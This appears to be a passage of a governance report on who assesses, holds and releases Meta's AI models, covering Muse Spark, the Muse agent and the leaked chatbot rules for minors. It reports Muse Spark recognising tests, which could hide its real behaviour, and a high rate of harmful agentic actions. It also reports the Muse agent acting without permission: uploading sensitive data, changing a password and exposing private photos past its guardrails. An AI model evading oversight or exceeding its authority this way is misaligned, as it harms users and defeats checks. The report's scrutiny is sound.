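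The review is part of what Meta calls a "Lines of Defense" model, a term banks and other large companies use for dividing up responsibility for risk. Usually, the managers who run a business are the first line and deal with its risks themselves. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line and challenge the managers. Internal auditors are the third, and they report to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs. The arrangement works only if the second and third lines don't answer to the managers they check.

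Meta does not assign its teams to lines. The Director does work that normally belongs to the second line but reports to the executive who runs the first. An "internal governance function" periodically reviews Meta's risk management and oversees the compliance of product teams. It could be a proper second or third line, depending largely on whom it reports to, which Meta does not state. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance in general and has no stated role in decisions about individual models.

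Meta has a whistleblower policy and is developing a further procedure for reporting catastrophic risk or breaches of the framework, which employees could use if they thought Wang had broken the rules. They could report anonymously and would get updates on what happened and protection from retaliation. Every report would ultimately go to the internal governance function, the Director and the Chief AI Officer.

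The governance function is a useful recipient for complaints because it probably sits outside the lab. The two officers are less suitable when the complaint is about a model they approved. Wang would read an accusation against himself, and anonymity may not protect the person complaining much when the core group building the models has fewer than 200 people and only a handful attended the relevant meeting. An exception for complaints about the recipients would fix this fairly easily. California's SB 53 has one for the whistleblower reports that companies must share with their officers and directors. Meta has not finished the procedure, so it may still add one.

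The framework gives Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, no stated power to approve or hold a model or to overrule a decision, though he could be among the unnamed "senior decision-makers" in what Meta calls its centralized review process. Under the written rules, a model he wanted to release would still need Wang's approval. But Zuckerberg is Wang's superior and controls Meta through his voting power, so in practice he could order Wang to approve the model or appoint someone who would.

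### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark

The framework requires Meta to publish a preparedness report with each broad release of a new frontier model. The report must give the reasons for deployment and "detail our internal governance processes that recommended the model". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* was the first report to which this commitment applied.

The report has more than 150 pages, about one of which covers governance. It identifies the two officers as the "key decision-makers" on the model's risk ratings. They coordinated with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the process ended with agreement on the scope of deployment and "sign-off on the risk threshold determinations". Neither decision is quite the same as approving a release. Meta does not say who signed off, who then decided to deploy Muse Spark, when that decision was made, or whether anyone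 objected. It is reasonable to infer that Wang approved the deployment, because the framework required it.

Meta therefore only partly kept its promise. The report gives outsiders the job titles of the people who rated the risk and the departments they talked to, but not enough to reconstruct the decision.

The report gives more detail about the rating. Without safeguards, Muse Spark performed well above human experts in knowledge of biology and in troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high". This was the cautious choice, and Google's framework does not clearly require it. After training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding monitoring, Meta concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower". In one set of tests on biological weapons, the deployed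 system refused 98% of requests. Meta's framework gives 80% as an example of an acceptable rate.

Muse Spark came much closer to another limit. The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score on a test of how often a model takes harmful actions as an agent. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta described the behaviour as "within acceptable thresholds". The limit may not have applied, since it covers only models that reach certain capabilities, and the Meta AI app did not let the model act with much autonomy. Meta published the limit on 8 April, the same day it announced the safety results for Muse Spark, so staff may well have known the score when they chose the limit. The framework doesn't explain the number, so an outsider can't tell whether they chose it for safety reasons or so that the model would pass.

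Meta announced the report on 8 April, but the published version is dated 28 April. Meta either published it 20 days after the announcement or revised an earlier version. The framework requires only that a report appear "in a timely manner", which is about as vague as the stages Google used to time its Gemini 2.5 Pro documents.

The officers also had to rely on test results that might have been misleading, a problem that even an honest and independent approver would have faced. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with real users. Meta found an effect on behaviour in 3 of the 20 evaluations it checked, none of them about dangerous capabilities. It also acknowledged that it could not rule out a model capable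 enough to make its results look credible.

Meta's later reports give less detail about who decided. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 2026), on a version that reasons for longer, still mentions oversight by the two officers. The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 leaves out the officers and mentions only "oversight and decision-making processes", although more was at stake. Meta was opening the model to outside developers, and for the first time it could not rule out a "high" rating in cybersecurity before safeguards. The officers may still have followed the same procedure all three times.

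### The same person builds and approves

Giving the decision to one identifiable executive has considerable advantages. If Muse Spark helped someone make a weapon, Meta's directors and a court would know whom to question first. At Google, investigators might have to spend weeks working out which forum or council had been the "appropriate" one. Wang can also respond quickly to bad news by ordering more training, postponing a launch, or giving the testers more computing power. The framework makes him responsible for providing the Director with enough computing power.

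Wang is judging his own work. He leads development, supervises the person who assesses the risk, helps decide the rating, approves deployment, and is due to receive the complaints. He and the Director also confirm each new version of the framework, so an executive who found a rule inconvenient could help rewrite it, although Meta has promised to publish the reasons for any change.

Some of Meta's practices reduce the conflict. The company keeps certain safety tests away from the teams that train its models, so those teams can't tune a model to pass. It brings in outsiders such as Apollo and publishes some unflattering results, including Muse Spark's weakness against persistent attempts to get around its safeguards. The two officers also rated their own model "high".

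That rating is encouraging, but the launch still went ahead because, by Meta's account, the safeguards worked well enough. It would be easier to believe the officers are independent if they were known to have rated a finished model "high", found its safeguards inadequate, and missed a launch date as a result. They may have done this without disclosing it.

Meta could get a more independent check without giving up clear accountability by keeping Wang as the approver and also requiring the Director's signature. This would mean changing "or" to "and" in one sentence. The Director would also need some protection, such as a rule that only the board could remove them. Otherwise Wang could get the second signature by replacing a Director who withheld it.

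### Meta's refusal to sign the European code

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. The Act still applies to the models Meta offers in the EU, so the company has to show in some other way that it complies.

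By refusing to sign the code, Meta avoided its requirements on responsibility for the most serious risks. Meta's framework is weakest on these points, especially on independent checks. The EU's AI Office can still request information from Meta under the Act, but it may have to ask for what a signatory would have sent unprompted.

Google signed the code, but the public knows less about who approves its models than about who approves Meta's, so whether a company signed is a poor guide to how much outsiders can find out about its approvals.

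### The six questions for Meta

1. Who assesses the risk? The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessment under the Chief AI Officer's supervision, and the two assign the risk threshold together. This is stated. Meta has not named the Director in the framework.

2. Who approves release? The Chief AI Officer does, which is stated, as is the fact that Wang holds the post. One passage lets the Director approve a model as well. That Wang personally approved Muse Spark is inferred.

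3. Who can hold a release? The Chief AI Officer can, which is stated. The Director can demand more tests or safeguards, also stated, but Wang can probably override the demand, which is inferred from the wording and the reporting line. The people who run the launch review can probably hold a release too, and this is inferred from the review being mandatory.

4. Who can stop training or internal use? Meta states that development of a critical model may continue only under certain conditions, but not who would give the order to stop. The two officers probably could, since they assign the rating and oversee access to the weights. Meta counts use by its own staff as a kind of deployment, so the Chief AI Officer may have to approve that as well. Both are inferred.

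5. Who can overrule them? The framework does not answer this. Zuckerberg can probably overrule Wang, which is inferred from his position. The board's general oversight of compliance is stated, but a power to reverse a decision about a model is not.

6. Is there a dated record of the power being used? There isn't one in the framework or in Meta's accounts of how it governed the three Muse Spark releases. The "high" rating in the report of 28 April 2026 obliged Meta to hold the model until the safeguards worked, but Meta gives no dates for such a hold and does not describe a refusal by either officer. Meta did delay a Muse model in 2026, though these documents don't connect the delay to either of them.

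## Delayed models at Meta in 2025 and 2026

On 15 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security. Three days earlier, Anthropic head Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down, and Zuckerberg offered Muse as an example of a lab setting its own pace. The post is useful evidence about who can halt a model at Meta, because the company's framework does not state that Zuckerberg can hold a release. Journalists had reported earlier delays to two Meta models, Behemoth in 2025 and Avocado in early 2026, but attributed both to weak performance.

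### What Meta delayed

Muse is a personal agent, as Infobae describes it, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it an advanced AI model. Known inside Meta as Hatch, it can send emails, book travel and make payments through a user's own accounts. Each copy runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers. The confusion is understandable because Meta has models with similar names, Muse Spark (released in April 2026) and Muse Wonder (released on 12 October). Griffin's *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026) distinguishes the agent from the models.

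The difference affects who had the authority to delay Muse. Meta's framework covers frontier models, and in early May the agent was still running on two of Anthropic's, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Meta planned to switch it to Muse Spark at launch, according to Sing Tao Headline's *Meta传推AI购物代理Hatch 目标6月底完成内部测试* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. The framework's two officers are unlikely to have rated another company's models, and Meta had already released Muse Spark to the public, so they may have had nothing left to approve.

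But an agent with access to someone's email and bank can do far more damage than a chatbot, even if both use the same model. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark had taken harmful actions as an agent fairly often. Someone at Meta should have had to decide whether putting Muse Spark in Muse required a new assessment, but no source mentions such a decision. Meta's mandatory review of every new launch probably applied.

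### Five months or two

Evidence of the original schedule comes from executives' later statements and from leaks. Nat Friedman, who runs AI products, showed Muse to Meta's board in February 2026. Vishal Shah, a vice president who works on those products, says Meta had a version it could have released by April, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. In NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, a Reuters story from launch day, he says Meta delayed the release in April to make the product more secure.

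The leaked plans have later dates. Kumari reported in May, in *Meta may soon introduce AI agents in Instagram to shop*, that internal testing was due to finish by the end of June. The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month* then reported that a broader US launch was planned for July. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Consumer-Focused AI Agent Could Be Weeks From Launch* (2026), The Information reported on 24 August, citing internal documents, that the agent could arrive within several weeks. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September.

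The delay therefore lasted about five months by Meta's account and about two by the leaked plans. Both could be right if Meta chose July as the new date after holding the product in April. But the April version may have been less finished than Shah suggests. To launch then, Meta would have had to run its flagship agent on a competitor's models or move it very quickly to Muse Spark, which had just come out.

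### What staff found in testing

When Meta's employees tried the agent before its public release, it sometimes failed to follow their instructions or led them to buy from fraudulent websites, The Indian Express reports. In internal posts from launch week, seen by Reuters, staff described Muse uploading sensitive information without permission. One agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos after being asked to identify the toys at a child's birthday party. Other complaints were about quality. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept getting logged out, and an agent meant to watch for tickets stopped after about 15 minutes. Another employee called Muse "the third participant" in a three-week honeymoon because it had been so helpful.

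Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters about these incidents. Shah said that nobody could rule out mistakes, and that the extra work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold". He meant Meta's minimum requirements for product safety, security, privacy, model performance and other qualities, which differ from the risk thresholds in its framework. As with Google's launch thresholds, whoever set or could relax these requirements had some power over the launch.

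Problems continued after the launch. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that by 18 November, Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. One employee received two bank balances that were not his, although he had never discussed banking with the agent. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to real customers. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had invented, and that it had already dealt with them.

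The delay may still have had something to do with safety despite these incidents, because a team can spend months on security and still miss things, especially in a product that connects to so many other services. But the incidents make the decision to launch in September more important, since some of the problems resemble ones that staff had already reported.

### Who held Muse and who released it

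"I held Muse back for a few months," Zuckerberg told the journalist Joanna Stern in an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. He said Meta had wanted to get privacy and security right. This is the closest thing to a record of halt authority at Meta, because it gives a person and a reason, and Shah's account adds an approximate date. His claim is graded as stated, but he was speaking after a successful launch, and the story made him look responsible.

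Zuckerberg also seems to have made the decision to release Muse. In August he met Friedman and Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, to discuss Instinct, a 14-person startup whose agent was becoming popular. Zuckerberg said that Muse was ready to release despite the risks, according to three unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, quoted in The Indian Express. Two of the three said that Wang and Friedman knew about safety concerns from recent tests, including a case in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release, and pointed to the earlier delay. The spokesperson was disputing Zuckerberg's motive, so the meeting could still have taken place.

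If this account is accurate, Wang, the Chief AI Officer, was present when Zuckerberg made the decision, but there is no sign that anyone needed his approval. Wang knew about the concerns but may have thought them acceptable, and he later promoted Muse enthusiastically, so the account isn't evidence that Zuckerberg overruled him. It does not mention the Director of Alignment and Risk, who assesses frontier models under Wang.

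Security problems gave Meta another reason to wait. Shortly before the launch, engineers found flaws that might have let an agent break out of its virtual machine, and at least one could have exposed sensitive internal databases. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that the issue reached Zuckerberg and that several teams worked nights and weekends on fixes. Three infrastructure executives wrote in an internal post that this work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it may have continued after the public had access.

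In this case, the feedback did reach the person who could have stopped the launch. Koebler's source at Meta felt that executives wanted the fixes done without moving the date, and described the results as "half-baked protections". This is one anonymous person's view, and Koebler notes that last-minute security work is not necessarily unusual before a major launch. Zuckerberg may also have heard that the fixes were good enough. Still, the launch went ahead on 8 September, which makes it harder to believe that Meta was willing to wait as long as security required.

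### Behemoth, Avocado and a delay for developers

Behemoth was to be the largest model in Meta's Llama 4 family. Meta had internally planned to release it in April 2025, alongside its first AI conference for developers. The target moved to June and then to "fall or later", according to Nusca's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), which notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) carried The Wall Street Journal's original account, in which unnamed people said engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Staff wondered whether it was enough of an advance to justify a public release. Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025) gives the same reason but relays the Journal's story, so it isn't independent confirmation.

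Meta delayed Avocado for a similar reason. In December 2025, Wang told staff that it would come out in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*. The New York Times reported on 12 March that Meta had postponed it from mid-March to May at the earliest. The newspaper's three sources said the model was behind the best systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. It had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5, but not Gemini 3.0. A Meta spokesman did not confirm a delay and said only that people would very soon see what the company had been building, according to Kanchwala (2026), *Meta's 'Avocado' AI Model Delayed After Falling Short Of Rivals*.

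Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, so he was right about "soon". Muse Spark was probably the public name for Avocado, because it was the new lab's first major language model and Watermelon, Avocado's planned successor, became Muse Wonder. If so, the delay lasted less than four weeks. The Times' sources may have been wrong about May, or Meta may have changed the plan again.

PYMNTS's *Meta’s Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Meta's leaders had also discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for some of the company's products but had not made a decision. This option may help an embedded lab that wants to hold a model. If the parent company's products can run on someone else's model for a few months, as Muse did during testing, holding the lab's own model need not delay the products.

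Outside developers had to wait longer for Muse Spark. Meta postponed their access several times and still had no firm date on 3 June, according to TechNews' *Meta 三度延期 Muse Spark 發表時程，開發者耐心快磨光了* (2026). Meta gave them access in July, with version 1.1. The framework clearly covered this delay, because it involved a frontier model and a wider group of users. Meta's concerns about the cybersecurity risks of version 1.1 might explain some of the wait, but this explanation does not appear in any source.

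| What Meta delayed | Dates | Reason given | Who made the delay public | Who reportedly decided | Do the framework's officers appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | April 2025, then June, then autumn or later | Weak performance | Unnamed people, through The Wall Street Journal | Nobody named | No |
| Avocado | Mid-March 2026, then May or later; probably released on 8 April | Weak performance | Unnamed people, through The New York Times | Nobody named | Wang led the lab, with no stated role in the delay |
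| Developer access to Muse Spark | Postponed several times; opened in July 2026 | None found | Unnamed people, through the press | Nobody named | No |
| Muse, the agent | April 2026 by Meta's account, July by leaked plans; launched on 8 September | Safety and security | Shah, then Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Wang attended the August meeting; the Director does not appear |

The officers' absence from the Behemoth and Avocado stories means little, because the framework gave them their powers over release only in April 2026, and Wang had not yet joined the company when Behemoth was delayed. Their absence from the Muse story is more informative, but it could mean that Meta treated the agent as a product and did not apply the framework's rules for models.

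Meta's executives spoke openly only about the delay that reflected well on them, and they did so after the product was released. Companies commonly do this, but it makes their public explanations a biased sample. Meta might have held back other models for safety reasons without saying so, for instance to avoid drawing attention to a dangerous capability.

### Why Muse was late

Much of the evidence is consistent with a safety hold. Staff had found serious problems, and Shah gave security as the reason a week before Zuckerberg's post. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent* described an extensive effort to make the agent safe while Meta was still preparing to release it, so Zuckerberg did not invent the safety work after the launch. But none of this evidence dates from April, when the hold supposedly began.

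Poor performance is another possible explanation, given Meta's record with Behemoth and Avocado. The agent was unreliable in some staff tests, and Shah's minimum requirements included model performance. The engineering may also have been unfinished. In May, Meta was still training the agent in imitations of websites such as Reddit and Outlook, and had not yet replaced Anthropic's models with its own. Or an ambitious schedule may have slipped for several ordinary reasons, and executives may later have emphasised the most creditable one.

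The delay probably had several causes, including safety work. These causes are hard to separate in an agent, because one that buys from fraudulent websites is both unsafe and not ready to sell. Zuckerberg told Stern that he had held Muse back to make it "a better product for people".

A launch-review record from April 2026 would settle most of this if it listed the requirements Muse had failed and named the person who refused the launch. If safety caused the delay, the unmet requirements would mostly concern security and privacy, and the product would otherwise work. Poor test scores or missing features would suggest that performance or engineering problems caused it. If the safety explanation came later, the record might show only a revised schedule and no refusal.

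A September version of the list would show whether Muse had met the April requirements or Meta had relaxed them after the meeting about Instinct. Such lists probably exist, since Shah was able to say that Muse had met Meta's minimum requirements. Meta could publish the dates and requirements and identify the decision-maker without revealing how to attack the product.

### Whether each lab can pace itself

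Zuckerberg argued that labs don't need to slow down together because each already has good reasons to be careful. A company whose AI harms people faces serious legal and financial consequences, he wrote, and people will not want agents that ignore their wishes. In the post, quoted by ETV Bharat, he said each lab therefore has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace. He wrote that Meta delayed Muse without first asking its competitors to delay their products. He also recommended outside advisers and evaluators, and said that using most computing power to serve people was safer than racing to build AI that improves itself.

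Muse gives the argument some support, because Meta apparently accepted a delay in a market it badly wanted to lead, without a regulator ordering it to. Other companies also responded to the risks of agents. Some banks and retailers blocked agents, and in November Apple restricted what agents could do on its computers.

These incentives look weaker in the details. According to The Straits Times, Meta's terms hold users responsible for what Muse does, which may shift some of the liability that is supposed to make Meta careful. Liability is also limited in a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The risk of losing users' trust only matters if people notice failures, and someone whose data appeared in a stranger's chat might never find out. Muse had passed 10 million downloads by November despite the reported problems. If the account of the August meeting is right, one small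 competitor was enough to make Meta less cautious.

Outsiders also can't check the reason for an unexplained delay. A lab that spent five months fixing security flaws could publish the same sentence about safety as a lab that spent five months improving a weak product. Competitors deciding whether to slow down and customers choosing whom to trust would learn very little from it. Outside evaluators could help if Meta let them read the April record and publish what they found, but an evaluator who only tests the finished agent can't tell why it was late.

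Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown again in October, when Meta released Muse Wonder. In a Financial Times interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*, he said AI could be "engineered with normal guardrails". In aviation and medicine, normal guardrails include safety records that an outside inspector can demand to see, but Meta has not published any such record for the Muse delay.

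## Meta's chatbot rules for minors in leaked and court documents

Some of Meta's internal messages about an earlier product, its AI companions, became public in January 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general filed them in court. AI companions are chatbots with invented personalities that people can treat as friends or romantic partners. Meta released them in early 2024, while its staff were arguing over what the chatbots could say to minors and whether parents could switch them off. In the messages, staff attribute the main decisions to Mark Zuckerberg, but the filing includes no messages written by him. A rulebook for the chatbots, which leaked in August 2025, lists the departments that approved it.

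### The leaked rulebook

Reuters reviewed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries Reuters' account. The standards defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. They covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the standards marked the outer limit of what a chatbot could do.

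Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also allowed some demeaning statements about racial groups, false stories about real people if the chatbot added a disclaimer, and some violent images.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. This is good evidence of who signed off, because the company recorded the approval for its own use rather than for the public. It is weaker evidence of who could have refused. If all three departments had to agree, any of them could have blocked the passages about children, and none did. If one department decided and the others only commented, the list of approvers makes the check look stronger than it was.

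Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders can't check what replaced the deleted text.

Reuters quoted several passages about children, and one treated children under 13 as a separate case, so somebody had thought about where to set the limits. A reviewer could easily miss one bad example in 200 pages, but this was more than one. Senator Markey told Meta in a letter that the approval was "inexplicable", even if the passage was an error. Stone's explanation also means that the people training the chatbots had a rulebook that contradicted company policy, and that three departments approved it without noticing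 or without objecting.

### How the staff messages became public

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before the companions came out, accusing the company of misleading the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram and of designing them in ways that exposed children to harm. Chatbots came into the case much later, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, used the lawsuit to request chatbot records. On 15 August 2025, the day after Reuters published its story, Senator Hawley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg demanding that Meta preserve its records on the chatbot rules and produce documents for Congress.

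Meta opposed the request in a filing of 10 October, arguing that it was "entirely infeasible" with two months left for gathering evidence and four months until trial. Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The messages he obtained became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the jury trial began.

Reuters' report on that filing is the main source for the messages' contents, and DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) republishes it in full. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* also relies on Reuters, so it is not independent confirmation.

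### What safety staff wanted and what Zuckerberg decided

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic companions under the age of 18. He did not think this "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it.

They may have got what they wanted. In a message from February, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing wrote that Zuckerberg believed adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance, and that companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. It is unclear what he wanted for older teenagers.

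Zuckerberg sounds more permissive in the summary of a meeting on 20 February. He reportedly thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", present the policy as a matter of choice and non-censorship, and let adults have racier conversations. The quoted parts do not establish whether "less restrictive" applied to teenagers or only to adults. If it applied only to adults, he did not necessarily overrule anyone on child safety.

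The evidence that Zuckerberg did overrule them concerns parental controls. In March 2024 two employees wrote to each other that he had rejected such controls for the chatbots, and that staff were working on romance chatbots that people under 18 could use. One said they had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the AI off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". The proposal was fairly mild, since it would have let parents stop their own child's use, and Meta could have kept the product running for everybody else.

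Reuters does not report the product leaders' reasons. They may have opposed parental controls themselves and cited Zuckerberg to win the argument, or they may have been passing on an order they disliked. At least one senior executive outside the safety team also objected. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He worried that such conversations could become teenagers' main use of the product, and he expected a public backlash. Reuters does not date his email, so he may have been trying to change the decision or complaining about it afterwards.

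Meta released the companions and minors could use them, but the chatbots did not reliably stay within the limits that Zuckerberg is said to have wanted. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, and Stone conceded that August that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Damon McCoy, a professor who testified for New Mexico, cited internal tests in which the chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The 67% is presumably the worst result, so the chatbots may have done much better in other tests. Still, a chief executive's clear instruction can fail in the product, and a record of the instruction alone would not reveal that.

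About a week before the messages became public, Meta announced that it had removed teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version. This halt affected a product already in use and shows that Meta can quickly cut off one group of users, even though its framework has no step for withdrawing a model. Reuters does not report who made the decision. The trial was about two weeks away, so Meta's lawyers may have influenced the decision more than its safety staff did.

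### Meta's objection

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". Meta's lawyers repeated the accusation at trial and called the state's investigation shoddy, according to Fortune (2026).

The objection has some force. The state chose messages that would help it win, and it had no reason to file any in which Zuckerberg sided with his safety staff. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages or memos cited in the filing. The public evidence about his decision on parental controls is a newspaper's report of the filing, which quotes an employee repeating what the generative AI leaders had said. A fuller record might contain a sensible reason for his refusal, such as a plan to build better controls later.

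Meta also had the complete set of documents and could have released messages that gave a different picture, though it may have had legal reasons not to. In the statement to Reuters, Stone relied on the documents the state had selected. He said that even these "clearly show Mark Zuckerberg giving the direction" that explicit chatbots should be unavailable to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

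In defending Zuckerberg's judgement, Stone also confirmed that the chief executive personally set limits on what a chatbot could say to minors. Meta and New Mexico therefore agree that Zuckerberg had this authority but disagree about whether he used it well.

By these accounts, Zuckerberg refused one restriction, supported two others, and wanted looser rules for adults, so the headline claim that he "blocked curbs" is too simple.

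### The chain, link by link

In this table, a claim counts as stated if it comes from Meta's spokesman or from the rulebook, which Meta confirmed as genuine.

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff advised against romantic characters under 18 | Messages from Sinha and Davis, January 2024 | Reported |
| Zuckerberg set limits on explicit chats with younger users and on under-18 characters | Meta's spokesman; an employee's message, February 2024 | Stated |
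| Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than those proposed | Meeting summary, 20 February 2024 | Reported |
| Staff asked for parental controls and generative AI leaders refused | An employee's message, March 2024 | Reported |
| The refusal was Zuckerberg's decision | Messages between two employees, March 2024 | Reported, second-hand |
| Legal, policy and engineering staff approved the rulebook | The rulebook | Stated |
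| The rulebook put Zuckerberg's decisions into effect | A resemblance between the two | Inferred, weakly |
| Zuckerberg approved the end of teenagers' access in January 2026 | His role in the earlier decisions | Inferred |

The link between Zuckerberg and the rulebook is the weakest. The view attributed to him in February 2024 and the rules that Reuters saw in 2025 both prohibited some sexual content for younger users without ruling out romance. But Reuters does not report when the departments approved the rulebook, so they may have approved it before the February meeting. Different people at the company could also have reached similar limits separately.

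The safety staff appear in this chain only as advisers. Davis wrote of pushing to block a feature, and another employee wrote of having pushed for parental controls, which is how people usually talk when they need someone else's agreement. Nothing in the quoted messages suggests that Sinha or Davis could veto a product for children, although both were senior and their job titles might imply that power.

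### What the court decided

On 24 March 2026, the jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury. On 6 August, he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million.

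His order also requires Meta, for five years, to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a child. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) quotes the first part of this wording, and Tech Policy Press lists the same prohibition among the judge's remedies. Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez expects the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Another New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in October in an unrelated case about the privacy of Facebook users' data (Business Today, *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case*, 2026).

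The judgment only weakly supports the account of Zuckerberg's role. Jurors had to decide whether Meta misled young users about the risks of its platforms, which they could do without deciding who had refused parental controls. The two-sentence finding on harmful chatbot interactions in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an expert on how people can misuse the chatbots but does not mention who at Meta approved them. Chatbots were such a small part of the case that the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a slide briefing on the verdicts, leaves them out.

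If the order survives the appeal, it will add a judge to the control chain. Zuckerberg could no longer decide to allow romantic chatbots for teenagers in New Mexico. The state's briefing also says that Meta must publish a compliance report twice a year, which would give outsiders regular information that they don't get from Meta's framework. The order may be hard to apply, though, because Meta can't protect children it believes are adults, and the judge concluded that federal law prevented him from requiring stricter age checks for young children.

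Biedscheid's reasons for not ordering changes to Meta's recommendation algorithm also included free speech and Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. His willingness to restrict chatbots may reflect a distinction that Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, drew when Reuters published the rulebook story, between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself. If courts accept this distinction, they may find it easier to stop an AI product than to change a social media feed.

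### Using a 2024 dispute to understand Meta today

When the messages were written, Meta had not published a safety framework or hired Alexandr Wang, who now approves its frontier models. Clegg has since left the company. The current framework covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not have settled the dispute. The messages therefore can't show that anyone ignored the framework, or that Wang would give way if Zuckerberg pressed him.

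Zuckerberg could also behave differently when the risk is catastrophic. He probably has strong opinions about what adults should be free to discuss with a chatbot and much less confidence in his own view of whether a model could help someone make a virus, so he might leave that question to specialists. But delaying a flagship model costs far more than adding parental controls, so he would have more reason to get involved.

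These messages are still useful because they date from the time of the dispute, and most of their writers probably did not expect outsiders to read them. Employees complaining to colleagues have much less reason to make the process look orderly than a company publishing a framework does. Meta's framework gives Zuckerberg no stated power over a release, but in the March 2024 exchange, mentioning him was enough to end an argument. The exchange is informative even if the generative AI leaders exaggerated what he said, because the staff who wanted parental controls apparently treated his decision as final.

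The Muse delay fits the same pattern, since Zuckerberg seems to have decided both to hold the agent back and to release it. The two episodes are more than two years apart, and most of the executives under him had changed, but his voting power has kept him in control of Meta. Together, the episodes make it fairly likely that he can make the final decision on consumer AI products whenever he wants to.

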